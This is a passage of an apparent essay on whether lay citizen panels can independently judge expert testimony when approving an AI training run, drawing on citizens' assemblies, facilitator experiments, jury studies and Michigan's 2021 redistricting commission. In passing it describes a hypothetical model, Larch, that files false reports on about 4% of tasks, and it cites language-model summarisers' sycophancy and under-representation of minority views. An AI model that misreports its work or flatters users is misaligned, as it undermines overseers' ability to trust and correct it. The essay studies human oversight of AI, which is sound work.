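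Ontario copied British Columbia's model two years later. French (2012), in *Second Thoughts on the First Citizens Assemblies*, reports that Ontario's 104 members were chosen and taught in much the same way but recommended MMP instead of STV. So having staff lead an assembly on voting systems does not in itself push it towards STV. But Ontario had different staff, a different political history and a different timetable, so its choice cannot show what British Columbia's members would have done if they had begun with MMP.

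French also quotes the main comparative study, *When Citizens Decide* (2011), by Patrick Fournier and four co-authors. They found no perceptible bias in how the staff presented the options, but said that the members had started out knowing almost nothing and that it was hard to believe the experts had no influence at all. One of the co-authors, Kenneth Carty, had been the senior of the two political scientists who taught the British Columbia assembly. He was therefore partly judging his own work, which makes the finding of no bias less persuasive and the admission of influence more so.

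For MMP to have won, 47 of the people who voted for STV would have had to switch, about three in ten of everyone who voted. Together, the order of work and the ruling on seats could conceivably have changed that many votes, but the dislike of parties was strong and Lang found it throughout the process. The staff's decisions most likely widened a majority that STV would have had anyway, though they could have decided a closer vote. STV won 57.3% in the 2005 referendum, just short of the 60% it needed, and 39% in a second referendum in 2009.

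A secretariat for keyholders would also be tempted to start with the option that is easiest to finish. Plain approval takes one decision, while approval in stages, with a test at each stage and a rule for what counts as failure, might take 15. A panel that ran out of weekends would be left comparing a finished option with an unfinished one. Lang recommends letting members settle procedural questions that clearly affect the outcome, but most of the members interviewed did not want more control over procedure, because learning about electoral systems was already hard. A panel might therefore need someone to tell it which procedural questions matter, and staff appointed by the panel itself would have more reason to do so.

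### The government that asks the question

British Columbia's staff interpreted a mandate that the government had written. The government has more control in Ireland, whose assemblies are the usual model for others. The prime minister appoints both the chair, who moderates the proceedings, and the secretary, who runs the organisation with the chair. In *Gatekeepers or Guardians?*, Saintraint (2026) contrasts this with a guideline from the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, which says that a team at arm's length from the commissioning authority should run such a process. Some critics worry that the chairs shape the outcomes through their choice of experts.

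Politics has affected the membership too. Ireland's first body of this kind, the Constitutional Convention, seated politicians alongside randomly selected citizens. The government dropped the politicians when abortion was added to the agenda. An independent member of parliament had demanded that topic in return for supporting a minority government. Ireland has since held five assemblies made up only of citizens, and the series as a whole has covered 18 topics.

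Irish civil servants gave Saintraint and a colleague a fair reply to the complaint about independence. They said the public already trusts civil servants to run its core institutions, so trusting them with an assembly should not be controversial. Ireland also has no established firms that specialise in this work, and hiring British ones would be politically sensitive. Outsourcing might also weaken public institutions by keeping them from learning to do the job. The civil servants' record gives the argument some support, since officials have negotiated with governments to pay members, improve random selection and open some assemblies to residents who are not citizens.

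How well the reply applies here depends on what the government wants. A government with no stake in Larch could probably lend the panel good staff. But a government that had promised voters a national AI champion, or planned to use the model in its army, would be appointing the people who draft the options for a panel meant to check it. An all-party committee like British Columbia's would do little to help unless the parties disagreed about the run.

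Irish governments can also decline to call an assembly. No law obliges them to, and the present government has not convened one. For keyholders, the effect of not convening a panel would again depend largely on the default. It would block the run if the panel's signature were still required, but would remove the citizens' key if the requirement lapsed without a panel.

A commissioning body can also keep the most contested question out of the remit, as six House of Commons committees did with Climate Assembly UK. In 2020 they asked 108 citizens how the country should reach net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. Parliament had already written that date into law, and the committees treated it as fixed, although some campaigners wanted a much earlier one. The organisers also divided the members into three groups for part of the programme, so those who studied travel in depth did not study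 home heating or food as closely. Both decisions had practical merit, since a panel asked to reconsider everything would not finish. But a commissioning body that asks citizens under what conditions Larch should go ahead, rather than whether it should, has already ruled out refusal.

### Facilitators with opinions

At each small table, the facilitator decides who speaks next, when to move on and what to write down. Lang saw small effects of this in British Columbia. Groups had to report their top three preferences to the full assembly, which tended to leave out minority views. When members questioned whether stable government was a good thing, several facilitators dismissed the objection among themselves as semantic, but Lang thought it was substantive.

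Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006), in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, measured the influence of discussion leaders in a national consultation. São Tomé and Príncipe, a small African island state, expected money from oil and consulted its citizens on economic priorities. The organisers picked discussion leaders at random from a pool of officials and civil society figures. Some led more than one group, so the researchers could test whether groups with the same leader reached more similar results than other groups. The identity of the leader accounted for more than a third of the variation in outcomes, and groups' answers leaned towards their leaders' own preferences. The researchers did not record those preferences until a week after the meetings, so some leaders may have picked up their opinions from their groups. Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*,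 think this is unlikely to explain much, because the leaders would have had to be both very influential and very easily influenced.

A leader could have such an effect by persuading the group, by misreporting the discussion afterwards, or because members keep quiet about views the leader seems to dislike. A secret ballot deals with misreporting and should reduce the fear of speaking out, but it does not prevent persuasion.

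Spada and Vreeland directly tested whether moderators could persuade the groups they led. At Yale in 2007, 107 students on a politics course voted on their own coursework without knowing that they were part of an experiment. They met in 24 groups of four to six, discussed each question for 15 minutes and voted by secret ballot. The majority's choice bound the whole class. The researchers randomly assigned some moderators to stay neutral and others to read out three short statements in favour of one option. Apart from reading these out, the partisan moderators could only nod or shake their heads.

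Students first discussed whether to write three short papers, or one short paper and one long one. Support for the short papers was 83% in groups with a neutral moderator and 14 percentage points higher in groups whose moderator favoured that option. Support for the option with a long paper was 17% with a neutral moderator and 20.5 points higher when the moderator favoured it. The 14-point effect is statistically weak, partly because so few students were left to persuade, but the 20.5-point effect held up in every check. A second discussion, about exams, gave similar results, but the researchers trust the first more because it could have affected the second.

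On a panel of 60, a shift of 14 points is about eight votes and a shift of 20.5 points is about twelve. Larch passed with five votes to spare, so if keyholders responded as those students did, facilitators who all leaned against it could have stopped it with either shift. Keyholders might respond less than the students, since they would have four weekends rather than 15 minutes, or more, since the students knew a good deal about coursework and keyholders would know little about training runs.

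The experiment does not show how much of this was deference, because the partisan moderators gave different reasons for each side. Moderators with one script told students that short papers on three topics would prepare them for more of the exam, and those with the other said that a long paper would help them master a topic before the exam. A facilitator who gives arguments for only one side influences the vote whether or not the students defer.

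A larger study found no such influence. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, brought 383 randomly invited Tanzanians together for two days to discuss what their country should do with its newly discovered natural gas. They randomly assigned participants to 25 groups of about 15, and facilitators to those groups. Participants' opinions changed on several questions, but not towards the views their facilitator had held beforehand. The estimate is fairly precise. If one facilitator was a full point more favourable to a policy than another, participants ended up about 0.02 points more favourable, and anything much above 0.07 would be hard to reconcile with the data. In one of the checks on written reports of the discussions, the reports leaned away from the facilitators' views, a result the paper's text does not discuss. James Fishkin, one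 of the authors, developed the format the experiment used.

The São Tomé and Yale studies both found that the person running a discussion can influence it. The Tanzanian study did not. Its organisers had read the São Tomé results and designed their event to avoid a repeat. They trained facilitators to encourage people to speak without giving any opinion, did not ask the groups to agree on anything, and collected each person's answers privately. The comparison with Yale suggests that keeping facilitators from giving opinions matters most. The Yale students also voted in secret and did not have to reach agreement in their groups, but their moderators stated a view and still influenced them. This is only a reasonable guess, because the two events also differed in length, setting and subject.

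Keyholders could adopt most of the Tanzanian design. They could vote individually and in secret, with no pressure for each table to agree, but unlike the Tanzanians they would have to produce a verdict. Spada and Vreeland recommend asking moderators about their preferences beforehand, warning participants that a moderator may influence them, and assigning moderators at random so that their leanings partly cancel out. In some groups, they also required everyone to speak once before anyone spoke twice. Although this rule favors neither option, it raised support for the less popular one by about 17 points in the first discussion, whatever the moderator did. It had no clear effect in the second.

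### AI facilitators and summarisers

Language models can now do part of the facilitator's job. The best-known system is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which was built to find common ground. As Tessler, Evans and colleagues describe in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), each member of a small group writes a short opinion. One model drafts possible group statements, for instance 32. Another predicts how each member would rank them, and the system combines these predicted rankings as if they were votes. The members write criticisms of the winning statement and receive a revised version.

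In experiments that Tessler and colleagues published in 2024, participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and the machine took seconds rather than minutes to write them. Groups ended less divided than they began. The first statements reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave minority opinions extra weight. The research team included several of the people who built the machine, but the results don't support the common fear that such a tool would override minority opinions.

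General-purpose summarisers may be worse in this respect. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, cite research showing that language models' summaries often under-represent minority views, which are also scarcer in the text the models learn from. They also warn of sycophancy, models' tendency to tell people what they want to hear. They still favour using AI to summarise, translate and moderate discussions among very large numbers of people, as long as it is kept separate from the formal decision. That separation would be hard to maintain for a keyholder panel. A model that condensed 450 pages into 30 would have no vote, but it could still influence the decision by leaving things out, just as the Larch secretariat, which had no vote either, left out the evaluator's doubt.

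Another problem is that the Habermas Machine selects statements that people will endorse, while a panel deciding on a training run has more use for an accurate account of where its members disagree and what evidence might settle those disagreements. All 60 keyholders would probably endorse "We support careful development with strong safeguards," for example, but it would not help them decide how to vote.

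Whoever configures such a system also chooses the rule for picking among drafts, which looks like a technical decision but affects the result. Suppose 45 keyholders would give a draft statement 8 points out of 10 and the other 15 would give it 2, while a milder draft would get 6 from the larger group and 5 from the smaller. A rule that picks the highest average would choose the first draft, by 6.5 to 5.75, but a rule that protects the least satisfied members would choose the milder one. Tessler and colleagues point out that a designer can openly adjust the rule to give a minority more weight. A human facilitator makes similar choices without writing them down, so a published rule would be an improvement if the keyholders knew it existed and had a say in it.

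Randomly assigning facilitators to tables would no longer help if they were all copies of one model, because the copies would probably lean the same way. Human facilitators have different opinions, which partly offset one another. A model is much easier to test than a person, however. An auditor could give it the same discussion a thousand times, changing only which side held the majority or what the secretariat had recommended, and check whether the summaries changed in ways they shouldn't.

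## What happens when lay people hear expert witnesses

A panel with a fair agenda and neutral facilitators would still have to decide which witnesses to believe. The two Larch witnesses disagreed about how much the model's false reports mattered, and both knew far more about AI models than the 60 people listening.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls the problem of a lay person choosing between two disagreeing experts the novice/2-expert problem. A scientist can judge another scientist partly by comparing the other's opinions with her own. A novice has no opinions on the subject, or none that she trusts, so she must judge the experts by other signs. The philosopher John Hardwig concluded that a lay person's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman is a little more hopeful, arguing that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons may still have grounds for thinking that one expert's reasons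 are better than the other's. He lists five kinds of evidence she can use: the two experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree with each, other experts' ratings of the two (including their qualifications), the two experts' interests, and their past records.

### Five ways to choose between experts

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only experts can check it, and exoteric if outsiders can check it too. The first Larch witness's claim that false reports become rarer with training is esoteric. But any keyholder can multiply the second witness's 2,000 tasks a day by the evaluator's 4% and get 80 false reports a day. She can also notice whether the first witness has an answer to that. Goldman thinks that if one expert rebuts every point the other makes, and the other never manages a rebuttal, a listener has some reason to believe that the first knows more, even if she can't judge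 the rebuttals. Quick and fluent replies are a weaker sign, because witnesses can be coached, and a developer with an expensive run at stake could afford very good coaching.

Counting the experts on each side is only useful if they reached their opinions at least partly independently. Suppose a keyholder is 60% sure that a run is safe, which is odds of 3 to 2. An expert who endorses 80% of safe runs and 20% of unsafe ones is four times as likely to endorse this run if it is safe, so her endorsement raises the odds to 6 to 1, or about 86%. The endorsement of a second, equally accurate expert who judged the run independently would raise them to 24 to 1, or 96%. But if the second expert always repeats the first one's opinion, her endorsement was certain once the first had endorsed the run, so the odds stay at 6 to 1, as they would with ten such experts. A keyholder who signs at 90% should therefore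 sign after two independent endorsements, but not after one endorsement that ten other experts repeated.

In general, once expert X has endorsed a run, an endorsement from expert Y multiplies the odds by

P(Y endorses | X endorses, run safe) / P(Y endorses | X endorses, run unsafe).

If expert Y follows expert X 80% of the time whether or not the run is safe, Y's agreement adds no evidence that it is safe. Her agreement counts for more if she ran her own tests, or if she looked hard for faults in X's reasoning and found none. Technical witnesses who had all read the same developer's results could check each other's reasoning, but they might all miss the same fault in the data.

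In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that the principle behind this argument is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower can be informative in at least one way. An engineer who always agrees with a colleague may have picked him because his earlier forecasts were good. Her agreement adds no new test of Larch, but the keyholders can learn something from it about whom to trust, though only if they know how she picked him.

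Goldman points out that qualifications, though easy to look up, are also a form of agreement among experts. Established experts certify newcomers who have learned the methods and beliefs they accept themselves, so a certificate is only as reliable as the field that issues it. Nobody licenses people to predict what a model that hasn't been trained yet will do. Keyholders would mostly see a witness's degrees and past employers, and many of the most impressive employers would be AI developers.

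Interests may be the most practical of the five signs to check, since a secretariat could require every witness to declare employers, grants and shares. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may prefer to pay for studies of their more promising drugs, so bias need not explain the whole gap, but the gap is still a good reason to check who funded a study. Outsiders would find it much harder to spot a bias that a whole field shares. Researchers who hope to work for developers have a reason to play down the dangers of a run, while grants from people worried about AI give researchers a reason to exaggerate them.

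Goldman thinks experts' track records may be the best evidence, because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. Few people can say now whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but everyone there on the day will be able to see. Similarly, keyholders could check whether the first witness had correctly predicted falling error rates for earlier models. Goldman concedes that a juror in a civil trial cannot look up such records, but a permanent secretariat could keep a list of witnesses' forecasts and how they turned out.

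Witnesses' track records are much less helpful for rare disasters. Suppose one witness puts the chance of serious harm at 1% per run and another puts it at 5%. The first would give ten runs without harm about a 90% chance and the second about 60%, so seeing that result only slightly favours the first. Records also come only from approved runs, because when a panel refuses a run, nobody finds out whether the witness who warned against it was right.

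*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* casts doubt on whether novices who hear conflicting testimony can reliably reach a better justified judgment, and argues for abandoning the problem. Keyholders could not abandon it, because they would have to vote. But if the run cannot start without their signature, those who remain unsure can refuse to sign. They could do this without knowing which witness was right, but they would block some safe runs.

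### When jurors cannot follow the testimony

Experiments on juries suggest that people switch between these signs depending on how well they understand what they hear. In 1996 Joel Cooper, Elizabeth Bennett and Holly Sukel showed mock jurors a video of a civil trial about whether industrial chemicals called PCBs had caused a man's illness. They varied how complex an expert's testimony was and how well qualified the expert appeared. The jurors were more likely to believe the better-qualified expert when the testimony was complex, but qualifications made little difference to the verdict when it was simple.

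Cooper and another colleague, Isaac Neuhaus, followed this up in 2000 by varying the expert's fee and how often he testified. Mock jurors neither liked nor believed a highly paid expert who testified often, and this "hired gun" effect was more likely when the testimony was hard to understand. So jurors who cannot follow an argument look for reasons to distrust the witness as well as reasons to trust him. This is close to what Goldman recommends and is a sensible use of limited knowledge. But these jurors are still accepting or rejecting testimony because of who gives it, since the same testimony from a different person would have led to a different verdict.

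Real jurors seem to consider both what an expert says and who is saying it. Sanja Kutnjak Ivković and Valerie Hans reported this in 2003 after interviewing 55 people who had served in seven civil trials. Jurors may prefer to remember themselves as having weighed the evidence. But they had also sat through whole trials and discussed them with one another, while participants in the experiments watched a short video.

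A panel could use these results fairly directly. If the Larch witnesses explained themselves well enough, the keyholders would have less need to rely on their titles. The witnesses could explain some things simply, such as the number of false reports per day. But even specialists find it hard to tell whether the model knows that its reports are false, and on questions like that a keyholder would probably judge an answer by who gave it.

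### Time pressure, technical subjects and a narrow choice of experts

The broadest evidence on citizens' assemblies comes from *Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens' Assemblies?*, a review of 92 empirical studies that Newig presented in 2026. It found substantial evidence that experts influence what citizens discuss and recommend. Some of this influence comes from deference to authority. Experts also influence citizens by framing the issue, affecting the agenda and knowing things the citizens don't, and facilitators pass on the experts' influence during table discussions. These effects are stronger when time is short, when the subject is highly technical, and when the experts lack variety or it is unclear how they were chosen. Citizens judge more independently when they have longer to deliberate, hear competing experts, keep control of their own work and have neutral facilitators.

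Only the abstract is public, so outsiders can't yet see how large these effects are or how many of the 92 studies measured them rather than just described them. The conditions also tend to occur together, so it may be hard to tell which of them causes the effects. A highly technical subject, for example, has fewer experts to choose from and takes longer to learn. Keyholders would still meet the first two conditions almost by definition, since they would have only a few weekends to study a highly technical subject. Whether they met the third would depend on who picked the witnesses.

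An experiment in Finland found that experts had less influence than Newig's conditions would suggest. In March 2021, 70 citizens met online for two days, about four hours a day, to discuss restrictions against COVID-19. Half of them questioned a professor of public law and a sociologist on the first day, then a senior doctor and an epidemiologist on the second. The other half heard the two pairs in the opposite order. The medical pair worried more about people ignoring the rules, while the law professor and the sociologist stressed basic rights and the social harm of strict measures. The researchers therefore expected each pair to move opinion towards its own concerns, and whichever pair spoke first to have the more lasting effect.

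Neither happened to any great extent. After hearing the doctors, the second group became clearly more favourable to binding rules over recommendations, but it moved back the next day after hearing the lawyer and the sociologist. Support for restrictions, measured on an index from 0 to 50, rose slightly in both groups. On the first day it rose by 0.66 points more in the group that heard about rights and social harm than in the group that heard the doctors. The researchers had expected the opposite, but the difference was too small to mean anything. Infections were rising at the time, and a separate survey suggested that this explained part of the general increase.

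With 35 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. It also compared kinds of expert, so it could not detect an influence that all four experts shared. But if the second group had voted after the first day, its members would have had a different opinion of binding rules from the one they held 24 hours later, even though the doctors had done nothing wrong. So a keyholder panel should probably not vote, or even settle its priorities, until it has heard from every field.

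The design may explain why the experts had so little effect. The experts answered questions that the citizens had written together in small groups, and there were no lectures or briefing papers. The citizens had also lived with the pandemic for a year, so they could weigh an epidemiologist's advice against their own experience of closed schools and cancelled events. Few keyholders would have comparable experience of large training runs, and they might not know what to ask at first.

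### Who agrees to be a witness

The choice of experts can be narrow without anyone intending it. In 2013 and 2014, three citizens' juries in Scotland, with 47 members in all, considered onshore wind farms. Each jury was meant to hear one neutral witness, two in favour of wind farms and two against. The organisers approached 25 people to find seven witnesses, and one of the seven came from the project's own oversight board because nobody else was available. Most of those who declined said they were too busy. All three witnesses in favour worked for renewable energy companies or a trade body, and all seven witnesses were men. A Canadian project on electricity approached 34 people to recruit seven.

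Recruiting witnesses would probably be harder for a training run. Few people can assess one, many of them work or have worked for a developer, and some would be bound by confidentiality agreements. The secretariat might look for variety in good faith and still end up with whoever is available. *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics* (2022) found no detailed and transparent account of how organisers identify and select experts, which makes it difficult for outsiders to tell whether a narrow panel reflects a shortage of experts or biased selection. Paying witnesses might widen the field. None of the ten environmental projects in a comparison that included the Scottish juries paid theirs, and five of the seven Scottish witnesses thought payment unnecessary or improper. The "hired gun" experiments give some support to their worry, although a standard fee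 from the secretariat would look less suspicious than one from a developer.

The Scottish jurors were harder to lead than the witnesses assumed. Researchers who watched the juries saw members press the witnesses on facts, refer back to the evidence in their discussions, and try to work out why the experts disagreed. The jurors also questioned whether the "neutral" witness was neutral. In interviews afterwards, several witnesses said they had come to educate people who knew too little. Four doubted that the jurors could learn much in the time, and one thought the jurors had taken in nothing. The witnesses each thought their own evidence was sound and their opponents' evidence was poor.

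The organisers asked the witnesses for their slides in advance, but none supplied them. Three witnesses later said that somebody should have checked the evidence beforehand. Checking testimony before keyholders hear it would catch false claims, but it would also give the secretariat another chance to decide what they hear. Publishing all the testimony would let outside specialists find the errors instead, as long as the material was not confidential and they had enough time before the vote.

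### Experts who help write the answer

Witnesses can affect the outcome by explaining themselves well, whatever the merits of their case. In *Climate change communication and public engagement in interpersonal deliberative settings*, Muradova, Walker and Colli (2020) studied the 21 speakers who addressed the Irish Citizens' Assembly on climate change. They used video recordings to score how well each speaker followed a communication handbook for climate scientists, which favours plain language, stories, links to daily life and a confident, authentic manner. Then they checked which speakers' proposals appeared among the assembly's 13 recommendations.

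The 99 members took up most of a speaker's proposals only if the speaker communicated well, but good communication was not enough on its own. It also helped if other speakers made the same proposals. Experts succeeded when they put forward many ideas, while non-expert speakers succeeded with one simple message that nobody else had offered.

These results are encouraging in that plain language helps people judge an argument for themselves, and a proposal that several speakers make independently may well be better than one that only a single speaker supports. They are worrying in that a confident manner is no evidence that a proposal is right, and speakers from the same field may repeat one another without having thought about the matter separately. The study had too few speakers (21) to show how much each of these factors contributed. Whichever mattered most, a keyholder panel could miss a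 valuable warning because the only engineer who had noticed the problem spoke badly. A trained communicator could help her prepare, and the effort would be small compared with the harm of missing her warning.

In many mini-publics, experts do more than testify. In Ireland they also helped design the process and formulate recommendations, and the staging of their talks emphasised their authority. In a Dutch exercise on climate policy, more than 10,000 people instead used an online tool to compare policy options, with experts' estimates of what each would achieve. The experts were less visible, but they had decided which options and effects the tool would show, and users saw the results as plain facts. A keyholder who read "risk of serious misuse: 0.3%" on a screen would similarly have no particular reason to ask who had chosen the definition of serious misuse, whereas they could at least question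 a live witness.

The French Citizens' Convention for Climate went furthest in mixing the two roles. In 2019 the government asked 150 citizens for measures to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". The government called the procedure "co-construction" but did not define the term. In practice a governance committee steered the work, while legal and technical advisers turned the citizens' ideas into detailed proposals. The citizens submitted 149 proposals after nine months, and the convention cost €6.7 million.

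Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues were among some 30 researchers who watched the sessions of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, with at least 20 present each time. In *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy* (2022), they report that the organisers, above all the governance committee, strongly framed the discussions, but conclude that the citizens kept their independence and freedom of choice. Their main example is the carbon tax, which the citizens took off the agenda.

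That is good evidence that the citizens could resist their advisers, but a carbon tax was unusually easy for them to judge. President Macron had called the convention in response to the Yellow Vest protests, which began over fuel taxes, so French citizens did not need an economist to tell them how such a tax would feel or how the public might react. It is less clear whether they could have resisted the advisers on the legal wording of a building regulation, or would have noticed a reason to.

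An earlier paper on the same convention, *Deliberating on Climate Action*, was more critical. It reported that technical and legal experts had significant input and that a strong emphasis on consensus left little room for dissent. Both accounts can be true, because the citizens may have chosen freely among broad ideas and then depended on the advisers for the details, with few chances to object if they disliked the result. Keyholders could likewise decide for themselves that they wanted longer tests, but how strict that condition was would depend mainly on how its drafters defined a failure.

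### South Australia's nuclear jury, 2016

The clearest case of a lay panel turning down a project that officials had recommended comes from South Australia. In May 2016 a royal commission advised the state to pursue a facility for storing and disposing of other countries' used nuclear fuel. It estimated that the facility could earn more than A$100 billion beyond its costs over its lifetime. The government, which was exploring the idea, put it to two citizens' juries. The first, of about 50 people, chose the issues that the public should discuss. The second, of more than 300, met over three weekends in October and November to say under what circumstances, if any, the state could pursue the plan.

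Two thirds of the second jury said the project should not go ahead under any circumstances, while the rest would have accepted it under certain conditions. The majority objected that Aboriginal communities had not consented, and doubted that the government could manage such a project. It also rejected the economic case, which relied heavily on one consultancy's modelling and, in the jury's view, on unsupported assumptions. The government dropped the plan the following year.

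Several features of the process favoured independent judgment. The question included the words "if any", which made refusal a valid answer. The organisers chose the witnesses for the first day, but the jurors could then pick others from a list of contributors to an earlier public inquiry. Some of the questioning took place in small groups, and much of the process was streamed or filmed, so outsiders could check what the witnesses said. The foundation that ran the juries also gave its participants critical-thinking exercises. By contrast, a lay commission in Michigan followed the advice of its own lawyers in 2021.

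Rejecting official advice is not always a sign of independent thought. A juror who would oppose anything the government supported depends on the source just as much as one who would accept it all. If the same royal commission had advised against the facility, the juror who opposes the government might have begun to see its merits, so this kind of opposition is also deference under the reversal test.

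Some of the jury's reasons pass this test better than others. The objection to the economic modelling was about the evidence, and it would have been just as good if the consultants had predicted a loss. Aboriginal consent was a question of values on which nuclear engineers and economists had no special authority. Lack of confidence in the government was distrust, but distrust can be a judgment on somebody's record, which is the evidence that Goldman rates most highly. The jurors could not inspect a facility that did not exist, but they had years of experience of the government that would have been responsible for it. They probably both judged the evidence and distrusted the people who supplied it, and each made the other easier, because people who distrust a forecast look harder for weak points and trust it less when they find some.

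The vote doesn't show how many jurors would have changed their minds after a second, independent economic study, so it is unclear whether the jury was mainly judging the evidence or acting on distrust or firm values. A keyholder panel could learn this about its own members by asking them, before they vote, what evidence would change their decision, and then requesting that evidence if there is time to get it.

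The South Australian jury is only a partial guide to how keyholders would behave. Nuclear waste is a familiar danger, and many South Australians had strong feelings about it before the jury met. Some of the distrust had a long history, because British nuclear tests in the state in the 1950s and 1960s had harmed Aboriginal people. A training run would produce no nuclear waste and need no site on anybody's ancestral land, and most keyholders would arrive without a settled opinion. They would therefore be easier to persuade, in either direction, than the South Australians were.

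But keyholders, like that jury, could refuse without first proving the experts wrong. It was enough for the South Australians to say that a single set of figures was a poor basis for such a large decision, and they did not have to produce a better estimate of the facility's profits. The Larch panel could say the same about a safety case that relied on one developer's tests. To approve the run on good grounds, though, its members would need a reason to trust the people who told them it was safe.

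## A lay commission that followed its own lawyers: Michigan, 2021

In 2021, a commission of 13 Michigan citizens chosen by lot could make a binding decision and hire its own advisers, which South Australia's jurors could not. The members followed those advisers for months, often unhappily, and drew 13 electoral districts that a federal court later struck down. *Opinion and Order* (Kethledge, 2023) explains how this happened. It is the ruling in Agee v. Benson, a lawsuit by 19 Black residents of Detroit. The judges could follow the commission's work almost line by line because its transcripts run to more than 10,000 pages.

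### What the law asked of them

American states redraw their electoral districts every ten years, after the census. State legislators usually do this, but in 2018 Michigan's voters gave the job to a citizens' commission. The secretary of state picked four Democrats, four Republicans and five independents at random from more than 9,000 applicants. None of the thirteen knew election law or had drawn a district. They hired Julianne Pastula as general counsel, Bruce Adelson as voting-rights lawyer, and Lisa Handley, a political scientist, to analyse election results.

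The state constitution gave the commission a ranked list of criteria. Equal population and federal law came first. "Communities of interest", meaning people with a shared culture, history or economy, came third, and fairness between the parties came fourth.

Federal law required the commission to pay some attention to race without letting it dominate, which is hard to do. The Voting Rights Act forbids maps that dilute a minority's votes. A map can do this by "cracking" the group, which spreads its voters so thinly that they lose everywhere, or by "packing" it into a few districts, which wastes votes that could have counted elsewhere. But the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection bars a state from sorting voters mainly by race unless it has an extremely good reason. In Detroit, where almost 80% of residents are Black, the members could hardly meet both requirements without legal advice.

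### How an estimate became a target

In February 2021, before the commission had drawn any districts, David Becker, a former Justice Department official, urged the members to look at primary elections, in which each party's voters choose its candidate. Detroit votes so heavily for Democrats that whoever wins the Democratic primary wins the seat.

Suppose a district has 1,000 voters, of whom 350 are Black. All the Black voters and 390 of the 650 white voters are Democrats, so any Democrat will win the general election by 740 votes to 260. But if Black and white Democrats back different candidates in the primary, the white voters' candidate wins by 390 to 350. Someone looking only at the general election might conclude that Black voters can elect the candidate they want, even though that candidate lost in the primary, the only stage where Black voters had a real choice.

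Handley analyzed 13 statewide general elections and one statewide primary, the 2018 Democratic race for governor, which she could not use because Black voters had shown no clear preference. On 2 September 2021 she told the commission that Black voters could elect their preferred candidates in districts where they made up about 35 to 40% of the voting-age population. She said she was not advising the members to draw districts at that level, only telling them that they did not need Black majorities. One of her slides even gave, as an example of unlawful cracking, a group split among five districts that made up 35% of the voters in each.

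Adelson, who spoke next, said that if Black voters could win with 40%, the courts would treat any more as packing. Over the next two months he and Pastula repeatedly told the members to bring the Black share of Detroit's districts down to between 35% and 45%, depending on the county. The lawyers were treating Handley's estimate of the smallest share that would work as the largest share the law allowed. Her caveat had little effect after that, like the evaluator's doubt in the Larch case, although here the members had heard the caveat themselves.

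The members reached the target by drawing long, thin districts out of Detroit into mostly white suburbs. They called these "spokes". Two of the districts changed as follows.

| Draft | House District 7, Black share | Senate District 8, Black share |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, September | 79.0% | 63.8% |
| Second draft, September | 66.5% | 59.1% |
| Early October | 39.9% | 42.5% |
| Final map, December | 44.3% | 40.3% |

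Senate District 8 joined parts of Detroit, where the median household income was about $38,000, to the suburb of Birmingham, where it was about $152,000.

### A check that could not fail

The members asked how they could be sure that they weren't going too far. Handley pointed them to a button in the mapping software that used votes from four past elections to show how the candidates preferred by Black voters would have done in a new district. All four were general elections, so the tool in effect checked whether a Democrat would win. Around Detroit a Democrat always did, so every district passed.

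Bad districts would have passed too, so these results were no better evidence than ten experts repeating a colleague's opinion. But each pass must have felt like confirmation, because it came from software rather than from the lawyer whose advice was in question.

The tool also made matters worse. When it showed Joe Biden beating Donald Trump by 87 to 13 in one draft district, Adelson used the margin to argue for keeping the Black share low, saying that adding more Black voters there would be packing. But the margin reflected party loyalty, which the tool could not separate from race.

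The members could have exposed the fault by trying the tool on a district where they already knew the answer. The Michigan Independent Citizens Redistricting Commission (2023) later told the court that candidates with solid Black support had lost four of 48 contested Democratic primaries for the state legislature in the previous decade. If the tool had shown an easy win in one of those four districts, the members would have learned that it could not detect the problem that worried them. Keyholders could test any safety score they are given in the same way, by asking how a model now known to be unsafe scores on it. Asking this would take no technical training, though they might need help finding a suitable model.

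### Doubts that went back to the same lawyers

Several members were uneasy from the start. Douglas Clark repeatedly pointed out that people in eastern Detroit had asked not to share a district with wealthy Grosse Pointe. Cynthia Orton disliked cutting up so many communities, and Dustin Witjes asked how much thinner the districts could get. The answer each time was that federal law came first on the list. That was true, but it was a good answer only if federal law required the target, which was in doubt. By October the members were using "VRA compliance", after the Voting Rights Act, to mean meeting the numerical target.

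On 23 September Adelson himself said primary results were really important in areas like Detroit. Orton asked whether the commission would get them, but nobody answered her. On 4 October another member, Anthony Eid, made nearly the same argument as Becker. He asked how, in a primary with two Black candidates and one white one, a district that was 35% Black could be sure to elect the candidate its Black voters wanted. Adelson replied that the commission had to work with the data it had. He also said he had never worked with so few contested primaries.

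By most of the signs Goldman recommends, the members had chosen good advisers. Handley had about 40 years of experience, and the Supreme Court had unanimously upheld the Arizona maps on which Adelson had advised. But Adelson mentioned that Arizona had plenty of primary results, so he had earned that record with the kind of evidence Michigan lacked. The three advisers' agreement was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because both lawyers relied on Handley's figures.

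The members had the power to hire these people but were no less dependent on them. When they doubted Adelson's advice, they asked Adelson about it. The commission also employed litigation lawyers with experience in the same field, but Kethledge's long account of the drafting never shows a member asking them to check Adelson's advice. A standing arrangement for a second opinion might have let the commission put Orton's question to another lawyer. Without one, a member would have had to propose, in public and close to a deadline, that the commission distrust its own lawyer. One member, MC Rothhorn, thought the commission could be sued if it did not even try to reach 35%. That risk would have made such a proposal feel reckless.

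Outsiders did offer second opinions. On 20 October more than 200 people spoke at a nine-hour hearing in Detroit, and most were highly critical. Researchers at Michigan State University reported that maps with no majority-Black districts were very unlikely to have arisen by chance. The director of the state's civil rights commission said the maps broke federal law.

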